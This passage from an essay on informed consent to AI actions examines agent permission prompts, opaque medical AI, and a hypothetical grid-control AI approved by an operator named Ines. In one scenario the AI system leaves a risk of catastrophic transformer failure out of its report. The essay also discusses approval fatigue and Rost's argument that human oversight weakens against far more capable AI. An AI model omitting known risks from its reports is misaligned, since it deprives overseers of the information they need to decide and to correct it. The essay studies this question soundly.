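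The study doesn't show that these approvals were failures of understanding, because Yan asked people to rate their understanding and didn't test it. Someone who approves an agent's request to call the airport and confirm a flight has probably understood the request. She has given the agent a new task, which she is entitled to do. Letting it read private messages is more worrying, and the third group approved that 17 times out of 23, but no real messages were at stake. The study is better evidence that a clear prompt won't keep an agent to its original task, even when the person answering it feels in control.

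### Whether clicking "allow" gives permission

As in medicine, people can receive the relevant information without understanding it. The full log contained every relevant fact, but the volunteers who saw it scored only 77 percent on comprehension. The linked summary may have improved understanding, but people who saw it still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Suppose the user with the invoices sees only the short description and clicks "allow". Defenders of the fair-disclosure view can say that he hasn't consented to sending the rows, because the company could have shown him where the file came from in perhaps twenty seconds. Millum and Bromwich's disclosure test is harder to apply, since it depends on what the consent-receiver knows. The agent's records show what is in report.csv, but nobody at the company has read them. Dougherty's version fits this case better, because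 it depends on what the consent-receiver can reasonably be expected to know. Millum and Bromwich can still reject the consent because the user doesn't know what he is permitting.

If he sees the linked summary and clicks "allow" anyway, whether his consent is valid depends on the mistake he made. He may not have read the summary and may still believe that he is sending totals. The fair-disclosure view can then accept his consent, but the minimal-understanding view gives the same reason as before to reject it. Or he may have read that the file contains raw rows but forgotten that he wanted to hold them back. He then knows what he is permitting, which is enough for Millum and Bromwich. On the main-risks view, it also matters whether he realizes that releasing the rows could do serious harm. The averages that Hossain and colleagues report don't show which of these mistakes people made.

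Fatigue also affects who is responsible for the user's ignorance. A user who ignores three prompts a day is much like Dougherty's pedestrian who walks past the warning signs, and it seems fair to hold him responsible for what he misses. It seems much less fair when there are sixty prompts in an hour, because the company decides how often the agent asks. Millum and Bromwich's warning about consent procedures that researchers know to be failing applies to companies too. If a company knows that after fifty prompts its users catch only about one dangerous command in twenty, it shouldn't treat the next click as permission to run one.

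## Authorizing AI actions that no human can fully grasp

A one-sentence summary could have told the user with the invoices what he was about to send. But AI systems may also propose actions that nobody can explain to the person approving them, no matter how good the prompt is or how long she spends on it.

### Four things a person might not grasp

When an AI system proposes something, four things might be beyond the person who has to approve it:

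- how the system reached its proposal;
- what the proposed act is;
- what would happen as a result;
- what the alternatives are.

Ellen probably can't follow how her surgeon judges which knees need an operation, and the surgeon may not be able to explain it either. Her consent isn't invalid for that reason under any of the four views. The views differ on how well she must understand the act, its consequences and the alternatives.

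The reasoning still matters as evidence. If the surgeon tells Ellen that one patient in a hundred gets a blood clot, she can ask where the number comes from, and the surgeon can point to the records of earlier patients. An estimate based only on reasoning nobody can follow deserves little trust until someone checks it another way.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) distinguishes opaque reasoning, which is hidden but might be revealed by better tools, from incomprehensible reasoning, which people could not understand even if they could see all of it. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) places AI systems on a range from completely explainable to completely unexplainable. He argues that some decisions of a superintelligent system, meaning one smarter than any person, could never be explained.

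### Opaque AI in medicine

Medical AI is usually the mildest case, because only the AI's reasoning is beyond human understanding. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a patient with prostate cancer whose physician recommends removing the prostate instead of monitoring the disease. Suppose the physician took that recommendation from an AI system whose workings nobody can trace. She can still tell the patient what the surgeon will do, what could go wrong, and that he could choose monitoring. If he understands this, his consent would seem valid on all four views.

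She may also have to tell him about the AI. He probably assumes that she weighed his case herself, and he might want a second opinion if he knew she hadn't. *Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* proposes that informed consent should cover what the AI does and its part in the decision. On this proposal, a patient can give informed consent to some uses of AI whose workings nobody can see, as long as the patient's decision remains voluntary.

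Consent forms are already long, and there is another reason not to disclose the use of AI in every one. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that a balance of values such as welfare and justice, rather than patient autonomy, justifies many medical decisions. A hospital doesn't ask patients to approve its laboratory equipment, for example, and it may not need their approval for some AI tools either.

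That argument is much weaker when software replaces the doctor. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania with CAD4TB, a program that reads chest X-rays where there is no radiologist. Based on an early study, if the program were given one person with tuberculosis and one without, it would rate the person with tuberculosis as more likely to have the disease 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. According to Brown and Yamoah, nobody tells the patients that software has read their X-rays or how often it is wrong. If it misses the disease, a clinic may send an infectious person home untreated.

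Brown and Yamoah distinguish the failure to tell patients that a program will read their X-rays from the technical opacity of the program itself. The first problem is by far the easier to fix, since almost anyone could understand the sentence "A computer will read your X-ray, and it sometimes misses tuberculosis." They also want a human to be able to override the program. Clinics use it because they have nobody to read the X-rays, so this will be harder to arrange.

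### Checking a result without following it

People can sometimes be sure of a result without following the reasoning behind it. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used an automated reasoning program, an older kind of AI, to prove that any colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue gives some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, a single colour. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. No human could read it in a lifetime, but a separate program checked it.

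The puzzle itself is easy to understand, so people know what the computer has proved. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), an essay on mathematics and AI, warns that this isn't always so. Before a computer can check an argument, someone has to translate the problem into exact terms, and the translation may have "smuggled in the wrong question".

The danger is greater outside mathematics. A computer might correctly prove that a power grid will stay stable if any one line fails, but a storm could bring down two. The proof would also be about a model of the grid, and the model might leave out a worn switch.

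### Options that fit no human concept

Checking works only if people can say what they want to check. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that humans could not have imagined and that human concepts describe poorly. Since no human can give an example of such an option, he uses the analogy of humans serving ants.

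In one of his scenarios, the humans get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they breed them on farms and release them beside the ant colonies. Nobody could have asked the ants about this, because they can't understand what an anteater farm is. In another, the humans may do only things that ants can recognize. When a fungus strikes, they lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. Elsewhere, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster, though not everyone on the council agrees.

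Conitzer's scenarios are about how to direct AI, but they also bear on consent. An AI that did only what people could recognize would keep their approval meaningful, but might let them die of something it could have cured. An AI that followed a council's interpretation of their wishes would have to decide for them, as the medic has to decide for the refugee, and asking them to click "allow" would add little.

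He considers the reply that AI may surpass people but not by so much that they could no longer contribute usefully to decisions, given effort and help. He doubts that anyone can be confident of this. He points out that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after physicists developed it.

The comparison with ants is imperfect, though, because nobody can tell an ant that there is something it doesn't understand. Physicists know which parts of quantum theory defy intuition, and a person can know that a proposal contains something beyond her, as the psychedelic patient does. That gives her some basis for consenting, but not much if she can't tell whether the thing is more like the antifungal or the anteater farm. She would then be agreeing to a surprise, like Cameron, with far more at stake.

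### A power grid that no engineer can follow

In a less exotic case, Ines runs operations at a company whose power grid supplies two million people. An AI system has redesigned the grid's controls, with new software that would open and close switches and adjust the output of power stations. Her engineers can read the code, but they can't work out why it does what it does or predict what it will do in untested conditions. The AI system estimates a 1 in 500 chance each year that the new controls will fail and cause a blackout lasting more than a day. With the present controls, the chance is about 1 in 100. The AI's supplier asks Ines for permission to install the software.

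The defenders of the four views had mainly patients and research volunteers in mind. The verdicts below are inferences from their accounts, not their own conclusions.

| View | What the supplier must disclose | What Ines must understand | Is her approval valid? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding-required | Whatever material facts she doesn't already know | The material facts about the software, its risks and the alternatives | Probably not as approval of this design, but perhaps as a decision to hand over control | Engineers could say how the software will behave in the conditions that matter |
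| Fair-disclosure | The estimate, the evidence for it, the alternatives, and the fact that nobody can follow the design | That she is consenting, and roughly to what | Probably | Nobody independent has tested the software |
| Minimal-understanding | The relevant facts that the supplier knows and she would expect to hear | That she is consenting, how to refuse, and what the software will be allowed to do | Yes | The software would do a kind of thing she isn't aware of |
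| Main-risks | The relevant facts that the supplier can reasonably be expected to know | The danger of a long blackout, its rough size, and the option of keeping the present controls | Yes, if the estimate is well supported | The estimate is little better than a guess |

If valid consent requires understanding, Ines's consent is in doubt because the software's behaviour may be a material fact. A reasonable operator would want to know what it will do in a heatwave, and nobody can tell her. But Ines could instead authorize the software to run the grid on her behalf, like a patient who leaves every treatment decision to her physician. She would then have to understand that she was handing over control, which is much easier than understanding how the software will use it. Her signature could be valid as a delegation but not as consent to the software's specific actions, so the supplier should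 make clear which it wants.

The fair-disclosure view has less support than usual here. In the trials that Sreenivasan defended, an ethics committee understood what the volunteers didn't. No committee can understand Ines's software, so the supplier would have to rely on tests of how it performs.

The main-risks view depends most on the probability of a blackout. Ines needn't know how a blackout would start, since under Dougherty's Assumed Risk Principle people can take responsibility for some things they have tried and failed to understand. But she does need to know roughly how likely a blackout is, and a good record elsewhere would be weaker evidence of that than she might expect. If the risk each year is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose 20 similar grids had used the software for ten years without a long blackout. Those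 200 years of operation would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only risks above about 1.5 percent a year, so the new controls could still be worse than the old ones. Ruling out risks above 1 in 500 a year with the same confidence would take about 1,500 years of operation without a failure.

Simulations could provide more evidence, but only about the failures they include. Software that reads X-rays is much easier to judge by its record, because it makes thousands of readings, and laboratory tests can show which were right.

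Ines might ask a second AI system to explain the first. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, argue that autonomous decisions always depend on support from other people and sources of knowledge, and that language models could give patients some of this support. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* identifies the difficulty that a useful explanation has to be simpler than the system it explains, yet keep everything relevant to the decision. That may be easy for knee surgery but impossible for the grid. Ines would also be relying on the second system as the man with an intellectual disability relied on his sister, but with fewer ways to tell whether its explanation was slanted.

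### A risk the system doesn't report

Suppose the AI system's simulations show that, in a rare fault, the new controls would burn out large transformers and leave several towns without power for months. The system leaves this out of its report, and nobody at the supplier has seen the simulations.

If an engineer at the supplier had found the fault and kept quiet, Ines's approval would be invalid on all four views. The answer is less clear when only software has found it. Since nobody at the supplier knows about the fault, it seems to count as an undiscovered risk under Millum and Bromwich's disclosure test, which would make Ines's approval valid. Yet the omission has shaped her decision just as an engineer's silence would have. Millum and Bromwich could avoid this result by saying that the supplier knows what its system has found, much as a company can know what is in its files even if no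 director has read them.

Dougherty's account again handles the case more easily. He allows for disclosure by an institution as well as by the person acting for it. A supplier that asks people to rely on its system's reports can reasonably be expected to test whether those reports leave things out.

Even careful testing might miss the omission. The supplier would then have done nothing wrong, but Ines would still be unaware of the gravest risk. On the main-risks view, whether that invalidates her consent depends on whether a risk that only a machine has discovered counts as undiscovered. It seems wrong to say that it does. The volunteer whose acquaintance had read an unpublished study could still give valid consent, but the acquaintance played no part in obtaining it, whereas the AI system wrote the report that Ines relied on.

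The fair-disclosure view could allow the supplier to go ahead, since it reasonably believed the report. The supplier would have to stop once the fault became known.

The system might also have left out the fault because the fault couldn't be expressed in terms that engineers use. In that case the system could at least report that there is a danger it can't describe, how likely the danger is and how much damage it could do. Ines could then decide whether to accept that risk.

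### AI that changes after consent

If the software keeps learning, the controls that run the grid next winter may not be the ones Ines approved. Steinberg (2024) calls this problem "radical ignorance" in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*. Some AI can change how it works over time, so nobody can know when they consent what they are agreeing to for the future. Steinberg concludes that informed consent to such AI is impossible.

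Consent to an AI action that no human can fully grasp is not necessarily invalid. Steinberg points out that people seem able to consent in other settings where they face radical ignorance. On this account, consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect the person's autonomy. Long-term psychotherapy is a plausible example. A patient can't know what she and her therapist will discuss in a year, but professional rules bind the therapist, and the patient can stop whenever she likes.

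Similar protections for Ines might include independent tests after every large change, a duty to ask her again before the software takes on anything new, and a way to switch back to the old controls. They would also clarify what she is approving. She could consent to the software as long as it stays within certain limits, even if she can't predict what it will do within them.

Protections like these fail if nobody can carry them out. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, discuss an actor who lets a company train a speech model on his voice for audiobooks. The model could later imitate him making political endorsements or giving financial advice. He may have a legal right to withdraw his consent, but the company may be unable to remove the influence of his recordings without retraining the model, and even retraining may not remove it completely. Similarly, Ines could not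 use her right to switch back if her staff had forgotten how to run the old controls.

*Online consent* defends uninformed agreement differently, arguing that people who click "I agree" without reading the terms can validly consent because they are exercising a right not to know. That defence doesn't apply to Ines, who wants to know what the software will become but has nobody to ask.

Rost gives a reason to doubt that institutions can always make up for people's lack of understanding. Governments can delegate decisions to central banks and regulators because someone can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. If an AI were far more capable than everyone who oversaw it, these safeguards would weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to tell good decisions from bad ones. Rost suggests confining such a system to areas where people can judge it by its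 results. The grid only partly meets this condition, because everyone notices a long blackout, but such blackouts are so rare that bad controls could look excellent for decades.

### Whether consent to such systems is impossible

Yampolskiy thinks people can't consent to superintelligent AI. In a podcast interview transcribed in the LessWrong post *Top 10 most compelling arguments against superintelligent AI*, he says that human subjects must understand what they are consenting to. He argues that they can't if the systems are unexplainable and unpredictable, so consent is impossible "by definition". He concludes that building such a system would be an unethical experiment on human subjects.

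The argument doesn't distinguish the four things a person might fail to understand. Patients validly consent to operations without following their surgeon's reasoning, so unexplainable reasoning alone doesn't make consent impossible.

Unpredictability is a more serious obstacle, because it affects the consequences. Yampolskiy argues for it by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as it is. The definition of superintelligence rules this out. At most, this argument shows that nobody could predict all of its decisions. A weak chess player can often see that a champion is about to take her queen, even though she can't play like one.

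He also accepts that people may be able to predict a system's overall results with some statistical confidence, even if they can't predict each step. The developers of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, didn't know which moves it would choose. Someone could still agree to play against it, knowing that she would almost certainly lose. Ines can consent in much the same way if she has good evidence about how often the grid will fail.

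These replies are weaker against the systems that Yampolskiy has in mind. If nothing limited what a superintelligence did, people might be unable to understand its actions, their consequences or the alternatives. Consent to "whatever it decides to do" is so broad that even Millum and Bromwich would struggle to say which rights the person had waived. A volunteer in the first trial of a drug at least knows what sort of thing the researchers will do to her, and that the worst outcome for her is death. Consent to unexplainable AI is therefore not impossible by definition, but Yampolskiy may well be right that people cannot consent to an unrestricted superintelligence. If he is, anyone who wants to build one needs a justification other than consent.

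### People who never approved anything

In the same interview, the host says he wouldn't drink something with a 1 percent chance of killing him, even for a billion dollars. Yampolskiy replies that superintelligence is worse, because everyone would die, so the drinker has no right to choose for them. This objection would hold even if the drinker understood the risk perfectly.

Ines faces a milder version of this problem. Her approval can release the supplier from duties it owes her company, such as the duty not to tamper with its equipment, but it can't waive the rights of a man whose home ventilator runs on grid power. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, observes that bystanders hit by a self-driving car were never asked to sign a consent form. Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, explain that American law no longer presumes a deal is good for society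 if it burdens people who haven't agreed to it, and that such burdens are a common reason for restricting what people may agree to.

The company couldn't realistically get consent from all two million customers. If one in ten thousand refused, 200 people could each veto the new controls. Levinson and Pozen note that when large-scale agreement is hard to reach, there is pressure to weaken the standards for valid consent. The company might, for instance, print a notice on its electricity bills and treat everyone who paid as having agreed. It would be more honest to admit that the customers haven't consented, and to ask whether it is fair to impose the risk on them anyway. Keeping the present controls also imposes a risk on them, and a larger one if the system's estimate is right.

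That question is for a regulator or a government, whose authority doesn't come from each customer's consent to the software. Rost cites the philosopher John Rawls's view that those who hold political power must be able to justify it with reasons that all citizens can follow. A regulator couldn't explain the design to the public, but it could explain the test results, the limits on the software and the plan for switching back. It couldn't settle the matter by saying that the AI knows best, because knowing more than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide for them. The man with the ventilator could reasonably ask for a backup battery before anyone turns on the new controls.
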